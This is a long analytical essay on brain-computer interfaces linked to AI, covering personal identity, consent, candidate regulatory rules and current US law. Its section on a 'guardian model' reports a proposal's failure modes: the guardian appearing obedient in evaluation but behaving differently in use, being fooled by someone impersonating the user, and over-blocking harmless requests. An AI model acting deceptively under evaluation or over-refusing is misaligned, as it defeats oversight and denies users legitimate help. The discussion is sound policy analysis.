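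In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark argues that people have always been hybrid thinkers who combine brain, body and tools, and notes that Plato already worried about what writing would do to memory. He cites evidence that human Go players became more inventive after programs surpassed them. But he also says people will need to learn when to rely on an AI's suggestions and when to question them, a skill he calls cognitive hygiene. The Go players could study the programs at leisure and disagree with them, so their gains are better evidence for the benefits of AI as a companion to thought than for those of an AI that feeds answers into the brain.

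The extended mind theory causes difficulties for both sides of the argument about limits. If the mind already extends into notebooks and phones, the skull is not an obvious place to draw a line. But the theory would also restrict companies. According to *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies*, a device that forms part of someone's mind might fall under their right to mental integrity. A company that changed the device's AI model would then be changing its customers' minds, and would need their permission. We can reach much the same conclusion without the theory, because taking away someone's wheelchair is a serious wrong even if the wheelchair isn't part of their body.

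### Would the person survive the upgrade?

Susan Schneider, a philosopher who wrote *Artificial You* (2019), argues that someone who tried to merge completely with AI might die. In a 2019 article for the Financial Times, she illustrated this with a story by the science-fiction writer Greg Egan. Surgeons put a small computer, called the jewel, into each newborn's brain, where it learns to copy everything the brain does. In adulthood, when the copy is perfect, they remove the brain and the jewel takes over.

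Schneider points out that the brain is working and conscious alongside the jewel until the operation. It is implausible that the jewel is already the person, since the person is plainly still using the brain, and just as implausible that the person's consciousness jumps to the jewel when the surgeons destroy the brain. So the patient probably dies and is replaced by a machine with their memories. Asking the machine wouldn't reveal whether the patient survived, because it would say the operation went well either way.

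She objects to the eventual replacement of the brain, but accepts that a person could survive more limited additions. Nothing that Neuralink or Merge Labs has described replaces brain tissue. Her argument is still relevant to merging because some advocates treat today's devices as steps towards a mind that runs mainly on hardware.

The objection that merging would be gradual weakens the argument from the jewel. In Egan's story there are two complete candidates for being the person, and the surgeons destroy one. If they instead replaced one neuron at a time with a chip that did the same job, there would never be a second candidate, and no single replacement seems big enough to kill anyone. But small steps can add up to a large loss, as in dementia, where no single lost neuron ends the person either. Gradual replacement is safe only if the chips can support consciousness, and Schneider thinks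 nobody yet knows whether they can. If they can't, the person might fade away while continuing to talk normally.

The philosopher Derek Parfit would have questioned why survival in this strict sense matters. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he argued that people should care instead about psychological connectedness and continuity. Connectedness consists of the links between a memory and the experience remembered, or between an intention and the act that carries it out, along with lasting beliefs, desires and traits. Two days of a life are strongly connected if at least half the usual number of such links hold between them. A life is continuous if each day is strongly connected to the next, even if its beginning and end share little.

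Suppose that a fraction *r* of someone's memories, aims and traits changes each year. The share of direct connections left after *t* years is

(1 − *r*)ᵗ

If *r* is 2 per cent, half remain after about 34 years, which is perhaps close to the rate of change in an ordinary life. If an AI link raised *r* to 20 per cent, half would be gone in about three years. The user would still lose less than a tenth of 1 per cent a day, so they would notice nothing and continuity would be intact. These rates are invented, but they show how a merge could be continuous and still, within a few years, leave the user with less in common with the person who bought the link than most people in old age have with themselves in their thirties.

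Parfit's view makes the upgrade less frightening because it removes the all-or-nothing question of whether the buyer survives, but it doesn't make every upgrade acceptable. An implant that doubled someone's memory but ended their love for their children would cut connections that matter most to them. And if the chips were not conscious, there would be no experience left to be connected to, so Parfit's view doesn't resolve that part of Schneider's worry.

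### Arguments from human nature

The arguments so far concern what a particular person might lose. Other people argue that some forms of merging would be wrong because of what a human being is, even if the user were delighted with the result.

In *Recommendations to the European Commission on Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Jotterand, Pouliquen and colleagues base their case on what they call identity integrity. They argue that existing proposals for rights over the mind protect thoughts, mental privacy and psychological continuity as though a person were a mind that happens to have a body. In their view, the brain and the rest of the body are part of who people are, because people understand space, time and one another through their senses and live out their life stories in a body. Identity integrity therefore covers the mind and the brain together, and in medicine it includes restoring them.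 They want European law to recognise identity integrity and to distinguish treatment from enhancement.

This explains something that discussions of data and privacy leave out. Even if no information leaked, a link that bypassed the eyes, ears and voice would remove the means by which people have always interacted with the world. It is much less clear what identity integrity forbids. Learning to read and grieving also change the brain permanently, so to single out BCIs, Jotterand and colleagues would have to say which changes damage an embodied identity and which develop it. Leggett's case is also a problem for them, because if the implant had become part of her embodied identity, the principle would seem to protect it from removal.

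The Catholic Church has made a related argument that has far more supporters. In *Magnifica Humanitas*, his first encyclical (a letter setting out Church teaching), Leo XIV (2026) discusses transhumanism and posthumanism in a chapter on AI. The National Catholic Bioethics Center's *Bioethical Insights in Magnifica Humanitas* describes transhumanism as the attempt to use technology to get past humanity's biological and moral limits, and posthumanism as the attempt to erase the boundary between humans and machines. The pope says technology can heal, connect and educate, but he warns that people may end up "having more without being more" and objects to treating human limits as defects.

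Fernandez (2026), the cardinal who presented the encyclical, stressed the pope's examples of people who made history more human, including Marie Curie, Dorothy Day and Maximilian Kolbe, along with parents, nurses and volunteers. Their goodness grew amid struggle and weakness, and the pope concludes that humanity, "magnificent and wounded", must not be "replaced or surpassed". Believers have a further reason for this view. They hold that God took on human weakness to save people from sin, so weakness can't simply be a design fault.

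A person can accept part of this without accepting the theology. People learn patience and loyalty largely by needing one another, and someone who saw every need as a malfunction might be unpleasant to be around. But a BCI would not make anybody invulnerable, since even Leggett's implant, which freed her from seizures, made her dependent on investors in another country.

Transhumanists reply that nature is a poor guide to what is worth keeping. Nick Bostrom argued in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) that cancer, dementia and a capacity for cruelty are natural too, and that a being with greater abilities could also have dignity. The philosopher Allen Buchanan, who is less enthusiastic, has made a similar point. He argues that human nature contains both good and bad, so calling something natural doesn't show that changing it would be wrong. *Ethical aspects of brain computer interfaces*,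 a review of the debate, also reports the argument that people have long absorbed tools and artificial body parts into their sense of themselves. That argument works well for a robotic arm but less well for an AI, which can make suggestions of its own.

Liberals can leave open who is right about human nature. John Stuart Mill's principle is that the state may interfere with a competent adult only to prevent harm to others, so a citizen who doesn't share the pope's view of a good life should not have to live by it. The pope's defenders could answer that such choices rarely stay private. If employers came to expect a neural link, other people's choices would put those who wanted to remain as they were at a disadvantage. This is a serious argument, but it rests on pressure and unfairness, so a liberal could accept it without taking a view of human nature.

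### When consent is enough

Most of what patients report is a reason for better consent and longer support. A ban on implants would have spared Galvin a miserable period, but screening or earlier removal could have done that too. The ban would also have deprived Leggett of the best three years she had known.

Consent at the start may not be enough. Zhao and Lin separate two questions: whether a volunteer validly agreed to have the device put in and later taken out, and whether the agreement to take it out still binds them after years of living with it. Nobody can know beforehand what losing such a device will be like. They propose asking again at intervals and letting people leave a study without giving up the implant. They also note that China's Hubei Province has set a price of 3,139 yuan for removing an invasive BCI but has no equivalent arrangement for keeping one. Leggett never wanted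 to part with her device, so asking her again would have done little unless somebody had also set aside money to maintain it.

A device that stimulates the brain raises a harder problem, because it may affect the user's decision to keep it. Pugh and colleagues contrast DBS with drugs, which wear off, so the patient regularly experiences life without them and has to choose to take the next dose. A stimulator runs until someone turns it off, and the patient judges it while under its influence. Doctors could schedule periods with the device off and ask the patient to decide in both states. This would work less well for the user in Bashkansky's 2035, whose brain has changed so much that switching the device off doesn't bring back the person who first agreed.

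This is a good reason to require more than signed consent for non-medical devices that alter mood or motivation. It is consistent with the moratorium that Bublitz and colleagues want on non-medical implants. Such a ban would follow from taking consent seriously, and it would last only until the evidence was available.

Schneider's argument could support a narrower and longer-lasting ban, on replacing healthy brain tissue with hardware. A surgeon can't obtain informed consent to an operation if nobody can say whether the patient will be alive afterwards. A liberal might still object that adults are allowed to risk their lives climbing mountains. Unlike a climber's friends, though, the patient's friends might have no way to tell whether she had survived.

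If merging with an AI were safe, reversible and harmless to everyone else, only the arguments from human nature would justify forbidding a fully informed adult to do it. But they would justify the ban only to people who already accept their premises, so they are a weak basis for a law that binds everybody.

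## Where a line could be drawn

A law that limits brain-computer interfaces has to describe the devices it covers in terms that an inspector could check. There are at least seven features it could use, and each would stop a different set of devices. The easiest way to compare them is to try them all on the same six:

- a cochlear implant, which stimulates a deaf person's auditory nerve
- an epilepsy stimulator like NeuroPace's, which detects the start of a seizure and responds with pulses
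- a speech implant for a paralysed person, with a language model completing the sentences
- a consumer headband that sends a healthy person's decoded intentions to an AI agent
- an implant in a healthy adult that only reads brain activity
- an implant through which a general-purpose AI stimulates the brain

The first three are medical, and hardly anyone wants to ban them. People disagree about the fourth and fifth. Nobody has built the sixth, but critics of merging worry about it most, so a good rule should prevent it and allow the first three.

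| What the rule bans | Cochlear implant | Epilepsy stimulator | Speech implant | Headband with AI agent | Reading implant, healthy adult | AI stimulates the brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancement | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Banned | Banned | Depends |
| Anything placed inside the body | Banned | Banned | Banned | Allowed | Banned | Banned |
| Writing to the brain | Depends | Banned | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Banned |
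| Devices the user can't switch off | Allowed | Depends | Depends | Allowed | Depends | Depends |
| Acting on brain signals without the user's command | Allowed | Banned | Allowed | Depends | Depends | Depends |
| Networked general-purpose AI | Allowed | Allowed | Depends | Banned | Depends | Banned |
| Non-medical use by children | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Depends | Allowed | Depends |

"Depends" means that the answer turns on something the short description leaves open, such as who the user is or how the software works.

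### Therapy or enhancement

A regulator could separate therapy from enhancement by asking whether a doctor has diagnosed a condition and whether the device restores an ability that the condition took away. This line is meant to keep healthy people from taking surgical risks for no medical benefit, and from feeling forced to take them. Bublitz and colleagues compare this pressure to the pressure to dope in sport. Once some people in a profession have enhanced themselves, others may accept risks to their health to stay competitive.

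UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, describes enhancement as raising mental and physical capacities "beyond what is therapeutically necessary". In their glossary, Jotterand and colleagues define it as improving or augmenting human capabilities through technology, and don't mention illness. Read literally, their definition would make a cochlear implant an enhancement, so a law would do better to start from UNESCO's wording.

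Even with a good definition, one device can be on both sides of the line. Musk expects Neuralink's visual implant to let blind people see infrared eventually. If the company added that in a software update, a treatment would become an enhancement with no new operation. A regulator could license each function separately. Performance is a worse test than function. Some Neuralink participants already control a cursor about as fast as people with a mouse, and if one of them became faster, it would be absurd to make the company slow him down.

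Sellers can also choose how to label a product, and they will prefer the label that brings fewer rules. A headband that reduces stress, for example, could be a treatment for anxiety or a lifestyle product. *Promise and peril in wellness neurotech*, by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, counted 153 consumer neurotechnology companies in 2024, up from 41 in 2014. More than a third of them target wellness, which includes sleep, stress and burnout.

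The biggest gap is in the last column. A doctor might one day prescribe the AI implant for severe depression. It would then count as therapy, and the rule would allow a general-purpose AI to stimulate the brain of someone who may have trouble judging what it was doing to them.

### Inside the body, and whether it comes off

A ban on anything placed inside the body is much easier to check, because someone has to implant the device. It would prevent bleeding, infection and abandoned hardware. It would also rule out all three medical devices, so it makes sense only with a medical exemption.

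The definition has to cover more than surgery. Subsense's nanoparticles and Merge Labs' proteins might not require brain surgery, but the user couldn't remove them. A sensible rule would therefore include substances and genetic changes that stay in the body. It would still not cover an ultrasound headset that stimulated the brain through the skull.

Some people would instead draw the line by whether the user can get free of the device. If that means removing all the hardware without a doctor, the rule excludes the same devices as a ban on implants. The table uses a weaker version, under which users must be able to switch the device off at any time without anyone's permission. A cochlear implant passes because its user can take off the part worn outside the head.

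Regulators should require an off switch wherever it is medically safe, but since a company could add one to almost any device, the requirement would rule out few of them. Some patients would also have trouble using the switch. A paralysed person can't reach one and would need a caregiver's cooperation to turn the device off. They could instead use a mental password like the one Kunz and colleagues tested, but it would stop only the output of a speech implant, not the recording. A patient with epilepsy who switches off a stimulator may have a seizure.

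### Reading, writing and acting unasked

A rule against writing to the brain would aim to prevent manipulation by banning devices that change brain activity without going through the senses. Bublitz and colleagues point out that people have some control over what they see and hear, and much less over a stimulus delivered directly to the brain. They think reading brain activity can be harmful too. It gives a company data that people mostly can't control, some of it about processes they aren't conscious of, and a ban on writing wouldn't prevent that.

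The phrase "without going through the senses" would exclude some existing products from the rule. Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) describe two sleep products, the FRENZ Brainband and the Elemind headband, that monitor the wearer's EEG and play sounds intended to change it. These are closed loops that consumers can use at home, but they work through hearing. If the rule covered them, it would be hard to explain why it didn't also cover a music app that chose songs based on the wearer's heart rate.

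Ultrasound causes a different problem, because a device has to send sound waves into the brain even to read from it. A ban on putting energy into the brain would therefore ban some devices that only read. The law would instead have to limit the intensity of the waves to a level that doesn't change what neurons do.

A cochlear implant stimulates a nerve outside the brain, so lawmakers would also have to decide whether nerves count. The epilepsy stimulator acts on the brain itself, so any general ban on writing to the brain would end a treatment that makes people's seizures less frequent.

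The next rule would stop a device from stimulating the brain, or doing anything else with a brain reading, until the user gives a command. It is meant to keep people in charge of their own actions. The epilepsy stimulator could not work under this rule, since nobody can approve a pulse in time to stop a seizure. The speech implant would be allowed because each attempt to speak is a command, even if the language model supplies some of the words.

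Bashkansky's version of the headband, which acts on passing thoughts, would break the rule, but one that asked the user to confirm each request would be legal. However, people who have to confirm every request soon look for a way to approve everything in advance, and if the law counted this blanket approval as a command, the rule would achieve very little.

It would also allow some versions of the AI implant. A user might ask a question in thought and receive the answer through brain stimulation. They would have requested an answer, but they couldn't have known what the AI would put into their brain.

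### The software and the user's age

Another approach is to regulate the software connected to the device. A regulator could call software narrow if it does one job, keeps its output within a range that the manufacturer has tested, and runs on equipment the user controls. A general-purpose AI can take on tasks that nobody tested, and if it runs in a data centre, the company can change it without touching the implant. A rule based on this distinction would target tampering, unannounced updates and manipulation by a capable AI.

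The speech implant is the hard case. A language model that only chooses among the decoder's candidate sentences does a narrow job, even if the same model could write a novel. But a strict rule would take away the program that lets Bradford Smith choose among replies suggested by Grok. It would also ban the headband, which is useful to its owner mainly because it is connected to an AI agent.

Narrow software can still do harm. A small program that made one company's app feel slightly more rewarding would easily pass the test. If capable AI models can eventually run on ordinary phones, network use will no longer indicate how powerful a device's AI is.

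The last rule would ban non-medical devices for children, whose brains are still developing and who depend on adults to consent for them. Medical devices need to be exempt because many people with cochlear implants are children.

A limit on children's use of neurotechnology has the widest support. UNESCO's recommendation would restrict that use to medical, therapeutic "or other well-justified purposes", according to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics*. Smedley (2025) summarises it more strictly, as advice against any non-therapeutic use. Under the looser wording, a school might well claim that a headset to improve concentration was justified. Neither wording would protect adults.

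### A combination that singles out the last device

No single rule in the table bans the AI implant while leaving all three medical devices alone. Two of them together come close. A law could ban a device only if

1. it stimulates the brain without going through the senses, and
2. a general-purpose AI chooses the stimulation.

The epilepsy stimulator meets the first condition but not the second. The speech implant, the headband and the healthy person's reading implant don't stimulate the brain. Only the AI implant meets both conditions. The law wouldn't depend on whether the user was ill or the device was invasive, so it would also cover an AI implant that a doctor had prescribed and an ultrasound headset that did the same thing from outside the head.

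One awkward exception is a deaf woman who uses her cochlear implant to listen to a chatbot. A general-purpose AI chooses the words, and the implant turns them into stimulation. If the law counts nerves as part of the brain, it would ban her from doing what hearing people can do with a loudspeaker. A visual implant that showed its user an AI-generated picture would have the same problem.

The law could exempt devices that only reproduce sounds or images that other people could hear or see. An inspector could check this by playing the same input through a speaker or showing it on a screen. The exemption is fairly safe because these devices give an AI no more access to a deaf user's mind than it has to a hearing person's.

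The second condition also needs a definition of "chooses". A doctor who asks an AI to suggest settings for a stimulator and then approves them has made the choice. The AI has chosen if it rewrites the settings every night and nobody reviews them, even though a simple program delivers the pulses. Rao's neural co-processor would pass as long as it learned a single job, such as moving a hand towards a target that the patient had picked. A controller that read a patient's messages and calendar to predict a bad day, and then adjusted their mood, would be much closer to what the rule is meant to stop.

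People who also object to operations on healthy adults need a second rule banning implants with no medical purpose. It would prevent healthy adults from getting the reading implant but still allow the cochlear implant, the epilepsy stimulator and the speech implant. Neither rule replaces the other, because they address different harms. Both would allow the headband, so anyone worried about it needs rules on what companies do with the data.

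### What people have proposed

Proposals for a ban are rare. The clearest is from Bublitz and colleagues, who want a moratorium on non-medical implants. It applies to selling the devices, so a company could still implant healthy volunteers in a study. Ending the moratorium would require institutions able to enforce the rules and a working Mental Impact Assessment. Bublitz and colleagues accept that developing the assessment alone may take years.

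They also want to know who owns an implant, and the AI that runs it, once the implant has become part of someone's body. They fear "app stores" for the brain and monthly subscriptions. In their view, the decision whether to merge minds with machines without a medical reason is too important to leave to companies and customers alone.

Bublitz and colleagues admit that moratoria have a mixed record. The one on editing the genes of human embryos, eggs and sperm is widely accepted, while others had no practical effect or held back useful research. They still think this one is justified because they see no pressing need for the devices. The moratorium would keep the reading implant and the AI implant off the market for healthy people, but wouldn't affect the headband or an AI implant prescribed by a doctor.

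A declaration by the Organization of American States seems to go further. Bublitz and colleagues quote its principle of "exclusive therapeutic application" for technology that enhances cognitive abilities. On its face, the principle has no end date and isn't limited to implants. But it is one item in a list of principles, and a government would still have to turn it into a rule.

Jotterand and colleagues' recommendations to the European Commission, dated September 2025, don't ask for a ban. They make four requests:

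- revise the EU's rules on medical devices so that riskier BCIs face stricter requirements
- include BCIs in the planned Biotech Act, so that it covers "human-machine hybridisation"
- set clear criteria that separate therapeutic devices from recreational and enhancing ones
- add identity integrity, their principle that protects the mind and the brain together, to the EU's fundamental rights

The first request relies on the precautionary principle, which their glossary defines very strictly, saying that nobody should develop or apply a technology unless it can be shown that it won't lead to a large-scale disaster. Hardly any new technology could pass this test, since nobody can prove, for example, that a headband worn by millions will never cause such a disaster. In practice, they ask for something much milder that resembles the risk categories in the EU's AI Act.

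The third request comes closest to drawing a line, but the recommendations leave the criteria to the Commission. They say the criteria will be difficult to write because people may use a medical device for non-medical purposes, and some designs are on the boundary between the two from the start. As they stand, the recommendations would forbid none of the six devices. They would put the headband and the healthy adult's implant in a different legal category from the other four, and the effect would depend on the rules for that category.

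The two groups also disagree about which devices to worry about. Bublitz and colleagues focus on implants because they are more powerful, while Jotterand and colleagues think non-invasive devices raise the most significant ethical concerns because they are already the most common on the market. Both have a point, since the total harm depends on how many people use a device as well as on what it can do to each of them.

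UNESCO's nonbinding recommendation, which its General Conference adopted in November 2025, asks governments to prohibit any pressure on people to enhance themselves, and any enhancement that undermines human dignity, identity or equal opportunity. It also asks them to say which uses are off limits. The phrase "equal opportunity" could cover nearly every expensive enhancement or almost none, depending on who interprets it. Bublitz and colleagues report that enhancement was one of the main disputes in the negotiations and had to be left unresolved, so the vagueness isn't surprising. The text is more specific about manipulation. Inside Privacy reports that it would prohibit recommendation systems from using neural data to manipulate people, which would apply to a headband that tuned a video feed to its wearer's brain.

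Other bodies have offered only general principles or have yet to report. Nougrères, the UN's special rapporteur on privacy, recommended precaution and informed consent in 2025. The German Ethics Council's *Neurotechnology* project was still in progress in mid-2026.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, published in March 2026, might be expected to ban merging. More than 900 people and 313 organisations have signed it, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and political figures as far apart as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. Its preamble criticises a race to replace people with AI and adds that "an influential fringe even advocates altering or replacing humanity itself." The PDF from the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that organised the declaration, links to Altman's essay *The Merge*.

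However, the declaration never mentions neural interfaces, implants or brains. The PDF also puts the institute's name under the preamble and says the signatories agree with the "spirit" of the principles that follow. A signature is therefore poor evidence that someone wants to limit BCIs.

Some of the principles would affect BCIs indirectly. One is that AI should not exploit data about users' mental or emotional states, which would rule out some uses of a headband's recordings but not the headband itself. Another requires an off switch for powerful AI systems but gives it to "human operators", who might be company employees rather than the people wearing the device. A third would prohibit developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and a scientific consensus that it is safe. That would remove the main danger that merging is supposed to protect people from. None of the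 principles would forbid any of the six devices as such, including the last.

### Governing the AI inside the loop

Bhattacharjee and colleagues want to control how the AI behaves instead of banning types of device. They start from the law on fiduciaries, people such as doctors and lawyers who must put a client's interests first because the client can't easily check their work. BCI users are in a similar position because they can't see how the software has interpreted their brain signals, and it may act within milliseconds. The proposal would therefore give the system duties of loyalty to the user, care in its design and testing, and confidentiality about brain data.

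A second AI, called the guardian model, would enforce these duties while the device was running. The main model decodes the user's brain activity and proposes an action or a transfer of data. The guardian compares the proposal with written principles, such as never sharing brain data without consent, and then allows, blocks or redirects it.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues give the example of a paralysed man who controls a robotic arm. His brain begins to prepare a movement before he is aware of deciding to make it. A system rewarded only for speed might learn to move the arm at that point. With the guardian, the system could use the early signal to make the arm more responsive, but it would have to wait for his conscious intention before moving it. It would also keep comparing its predictions with his deliberate actions and recalibrate if they diverged. This makes the rule against acting without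 a command more precise, and he wouldn't have to confirm each movement.

Experts in ethics, medicine and law would train the guardian by scoring its decisions in simulated cases. It would also learn from examples of how doctors and lawyers handle sensitive information. Testers would then try to trick it. Restrictions in the software and the chips would limit what the main model could access even if the guardian failed.

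The plan depends on the guardian being reliable, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe ways it could fail. It could learn to appear obedient during evaluation and behave differently in use. It could leak data in a situation its training didn't cover, such as a demand from the police. Someone might pretend to be the user and ask it to export the recordings. It could also become so cautious that it blocks harmless requests.

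Small error rates matter at this speed. Suppose the main model proposes ten actions a second for 16 hours a day, or 576,000 actions a day. If the guardian wrongly blocks one in 10,000, the user will get about 58 unexplained refusals every day. The company could make the guardian more permissive, but the guardian would then let more harmful actions through.

The guardian would also have trouble determining what the user wants. If it relies on the same decoder as the main model, any misreading will affect both, and the guardian will approve an action the user never intended. Checking actions one at a time can also miss gradual change, because thousands of acceptable nudges can add up to a large change in someone's mood or habits. Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose continuous monitoring to catch this kind of drift, but the monitor would have to distinguish changes caused by the device from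 ordinary changes of mind.

These problems are worst for the AI implant, where the guardian would have to supervise a general-purpose AI that might be more capable than itself. Developers would also have trained the guardian with much the same methods that had left the main AI in need of supervision. A defender could reply that checking a proposal is often easier than producing one. That is true of a rule such as "never send raw recordings to anyone", which engineers may be able to enforce with a mathematical proof, but much less true of "act in the user's best interest", because nobody can define that precisely enough to prove anything about it.

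For this reason Bhattacharjee and colleagues supplement the guardian with human oversight, company structures that protect users from pressure for profit, international coordination and binding law. Their draft amendment to California's privacy act would impose the three duties on any business that collects or processes neural data. The business would owe these duties even if its guardian failed, so a user could hold it responsible for the failure.

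The legal duty would apply to the headband, which a moratorium on implants would not cover. The duty is broader than the loyalty principle in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which covers only AI doing the work of professions that already have such duties, including medicine, law and therapy. It could also be more flexible than a ban. Bhattacharjee and colleagues argue that low-resolution EEG may reveal little more than other personal data, so treating all brain recordings as equally sensitive would hold back research for little benefit.

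A duty of loyalty would still allow the AI implant if its maker could argue that the stimulation was good for the user. With a reading device, a court could compare what the company did with what the user says they wanted. But if the AI implant has been changing the user's moods and preferences for years, their testimony is much weaker evidence. This is a reason to have a fixed rule for the implant, even if a duty of loyalty is enough for other devices.

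## What existing law permits and forbids

Suppose a company has built two versions of an implant that connects a healthy adult to an AI assistant. The first only reads brain activity. The second also stimulates the brain, so the AI can answer without going through the user's eyes or ears. No law in the United States, the European Union or China forbids either version by name, but the company would struggle to sell them, mainly because of medical device rules that lawmakers wrote with patients in mind.

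### A trial on healthy Americans

An experimental brain implant poses a serious risk, so a company needs approval from the FDA and an ethics committee before it can test one in a person. The FDA can refuse a trial if the risks aren't outweighed by the expected benefits to participants and the importance of the knowledge to be gained.

A brain implant might let a paralysed person talk again, but a healthy person has much less to gain from the same surgery. A company testing implants in healthy people would therefore have to rely on the value of the knowledge gained to justify the risk. That might be enough for a small trial, but there is no published standard for such a trial. FDA's *Implanted Brain-Computer Interface (BCI) Devices for Patients with Paralysis or Amputation* (2021) is non-binding and covers only implants that restore lost movement or sensation. It advises companies with other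 uses in mind to ask the agency for feedback before they apply.

Connecting the implant to an AI might be the easier part. In August 2026 the FDA agreed that people in Paradromics' trial could use their own laptops, tablets and phones without separate approval for each device model (Shryock, 2026, *FDA expands device compatibility for Paradromics' brain-computer interface*). The decision concerns computers rather than AI models, but someone who controls an internet-connected laptop can open a chatbot on it.

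### Selling the implant

The company might first argue that its product isn't a medical device. Under federal law, a product is a device if its maker intends it to affect the structure or any function of the body, even if it treats no disease. The stimulating version clearly qualifies. The reading version is less clear, because in 2002 the FDA decided that VeriChip, an identification chip injected under the skin, was not a medical device when sold for security or payments. The company could make the same argument for an implant that only sends commands, but a judge would probably treat electrodes in the cortex differently from a chip injected into the arm.

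The FDA generally doesn't review low-risk "wellness" products, such as headbands that promise better sleep or concentration, but it doesn't count implants as low-risk.

The implant would therefore most likely need premarket approval, the FDA's strictest review. The law requires the agency to weigh the probable benefit to health against the probable risk of injury or illness. Quicker access to a chatbot is hardly a benefit to health, though a lasting improvement in memory might be. The FDA can approve implants for healthy people, as it did in 2006 with silicone breast implants for cosmetic enlargement. But for an implant that requires opening the skull, a company would need very good evidence of safety and a benefit that the FDA recognised.

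The company couldn't use the lighter route for rare conditions either. FDA's *Regulatory Overview for Neurological Devices* explains that this route waives the usual proof of effectiveness for devices that serve no more than 8,000 patients in the United States. The device must treat or diagnose a disease, and the company's customers don't have one.

The FDA can approve brain stimulation devices for use at home. In December 2025, it approved Flow Neuroscience's FL-100, a prescription device for people with depression (Hethcoat, 2026, *The Brain-Computer Interface Race Is On*). However, those users have a diagnosis and don't need surgery.

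A company that wants to sell brain implants to healthy people may have the best chance if it starts with patients. Once the FDA has approved a device for one purpose, federal law generally leaves doctors free to use it for another. The company couldn't advertise the implant to healthy people, and a surgeon who gave it to a healthy person would risk a lawsuit or the loss of a medical licence. Still, a few wealthy customers might find a willing surgeon.

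The FDA could restrict who may implant a brain-computer interface. Since 2022 it has also been able to ban a device for one use while leaving its other uses legal. To do so, it would have to show deception or an unreasonable and substantial risk of illness or injury, so it couldn't ban a use simply because it disapproved of merging with AI.

Some people in Washington want faster approvals. NSCEB's *Securing U.S. Leadership in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026), a paper by the staff of a national commission on biotechnology, complains that the FDA can't keep up with the technology and that Medicare doesn't cover implantable BCIs. It lists improving soldiers' abilities among the possible benefits but proposes no separate standard for healthy users.

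### American rules on brain data

The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law to govern what a company does with recordings from an approved brain implant. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can pursue companies that treat customers unfairly or deceive them, including in how they use neural data. But Antonopoulos writes in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* that the FTC works case by case and can't directly regulate medical devices.

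The MIND Act would begin to address this. Three Democratic senators introduced the bill in September 2025 (Inside Privacy, 2025). It would require the FTC to study how existing law governs neural data and where more regulation is needed, and the White House science office to issue guidance for federal agencies. In May 2026 the bill was still in the Senate Commerce Committee with no vote scheduled (Modern Action, *MIND Act of 2025*). It will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. Even if it became law, the company could keep selling while the FTC did its study.

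States have moved faster. Five had passed laws on neural data by July 2026, according to Pluribus News' *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream* (2026), and Delaware has since become the sixth. Most of these laws add brain data to existing privacy rules, but Vermont's works differently.

| State | Neural data covered | Main protection | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Brain and other nerves, if used for identification | Extra protection as sensitive data | August 2024 |
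| California | Brain and other nerves | Users can delete the data, limit its use and opt out of its sale | January 2025 |
| Montana | Brain and other nerves | Much the same protection as genetic data | October 2025 |
| Connecticut | Central nervous system only | Consent before processing | July 2026 |
| Delaware | Neural data, listed as sensitive | Sale only with consent and if the requested service strictly needs it | January 2027 |

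The details of the first four come from *U.S. State Legislation to Protect Neural Data* (2026), a briefing by the Neurorights Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns for such laws. CoastTV's *Meyer signs two bills expanding data privacy protections in Delaware* reports Delaware's sales rule, and Mondaq's *Delaware Joins The "Fun," Amends State Consumer Privacy Law* (2026) gives its start date.

These definitions leave large gaps. Mondaq's *You Read My Mind* explains that Colorado protects neural data only as part of "biological data", a category limited to data that a company uses, or intends to use, to identify people. A company that used recordings only to work out what its customers wanted could argue that the law didn't apply. Connecticut's definition leaves out the nerves of the arms and legs, so it wouldn't cover a wristband that read nerve signals on their way to the hand.

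Montana's law uses the term "mental augmentation" only to help define which technology produces protected data. It defines the term as improving human cognition and behaviour by directly recording or manipulating neural activity. Under this law, a company may enhance its customers as much as they want if it handles their recordings properly.

People also disagree about whether neural data is the right thing to protect. In *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind*, Solove (2026) argues that companies can learn a great deal about people's mental activity from other data, so protecting brain recordings alone won't keep the mind private. The Neurorights Foundation advises states to leave such inferences out of their laws. It says the other data is much less sensitive, and that all four states in its briefing considered broader protection and rejected it.

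The Foundation may be right about what legislatures will pass, but that doesn't answer Solove's argument. A company forbidden to use brain recordings to hold a viewer's attention could go back to using clicks and viewing times. Delaware goes somewhat further by also protecting inferences that reveal a sensitive category, such as a mental health condition. An inference that someone is bored would probably not qualify.

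### Employers and implants

About 14 states have passed laws against compulsory microchip implants for workers, according to *Washington State Tells Employers Not to Get Under Their Employees’ Skin* (Gibson, 2026). Washington, the latest, passed its law in March 2026. Employers there may not require, pressure or ask workers to have a chip implanted, though workers may get one on their own initiative. Nevada forbids even voluntary chipping of workers, and Alabama makes violations a felony, according to *Businesses can’t require microchip implants for workers under new WA law* (Washington State Standard, 2026).

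Washington's definition of a microchip might also cover a brain implant, although legislators had identification chips in mind. SlashGear's *New Bill Would Ban Bosses From Forcing Microchip Implants In Employees* quotes the definition as a device under the skin that contains a unique identification number and personal information that an external device can retrieve. A wireless BCI under the scalp could easily fit that description. The exemption for medical devices applies only while they serve medical purposes, so it wouldn't help an employer who wanted healthy staff to have the company's implant. Because the definition is limited to devices under the skin, the employer could still require staff to wear a BCI headband.

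California has partly closed that gap. Starting January 1, 2027, employers there may not use AI surveillance tools to collect workers' neural data or infer their emotions. Hunton's *California Enacts New Restrictions on AI-Based Employee Monitoring* (2026) lists an exception for tools that ensure safety, which might cover a headband that detects drowsy drivers. The civil penalty is at most $500 per violation. Workers can't sue under the new law, but another California statute lets them seek penalties on the state's behalf, according to National Law Review's *California Governor Signs 3 Bills Targeting AI and Workplace Surveillance* (2026).

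### The rule Vermont left out

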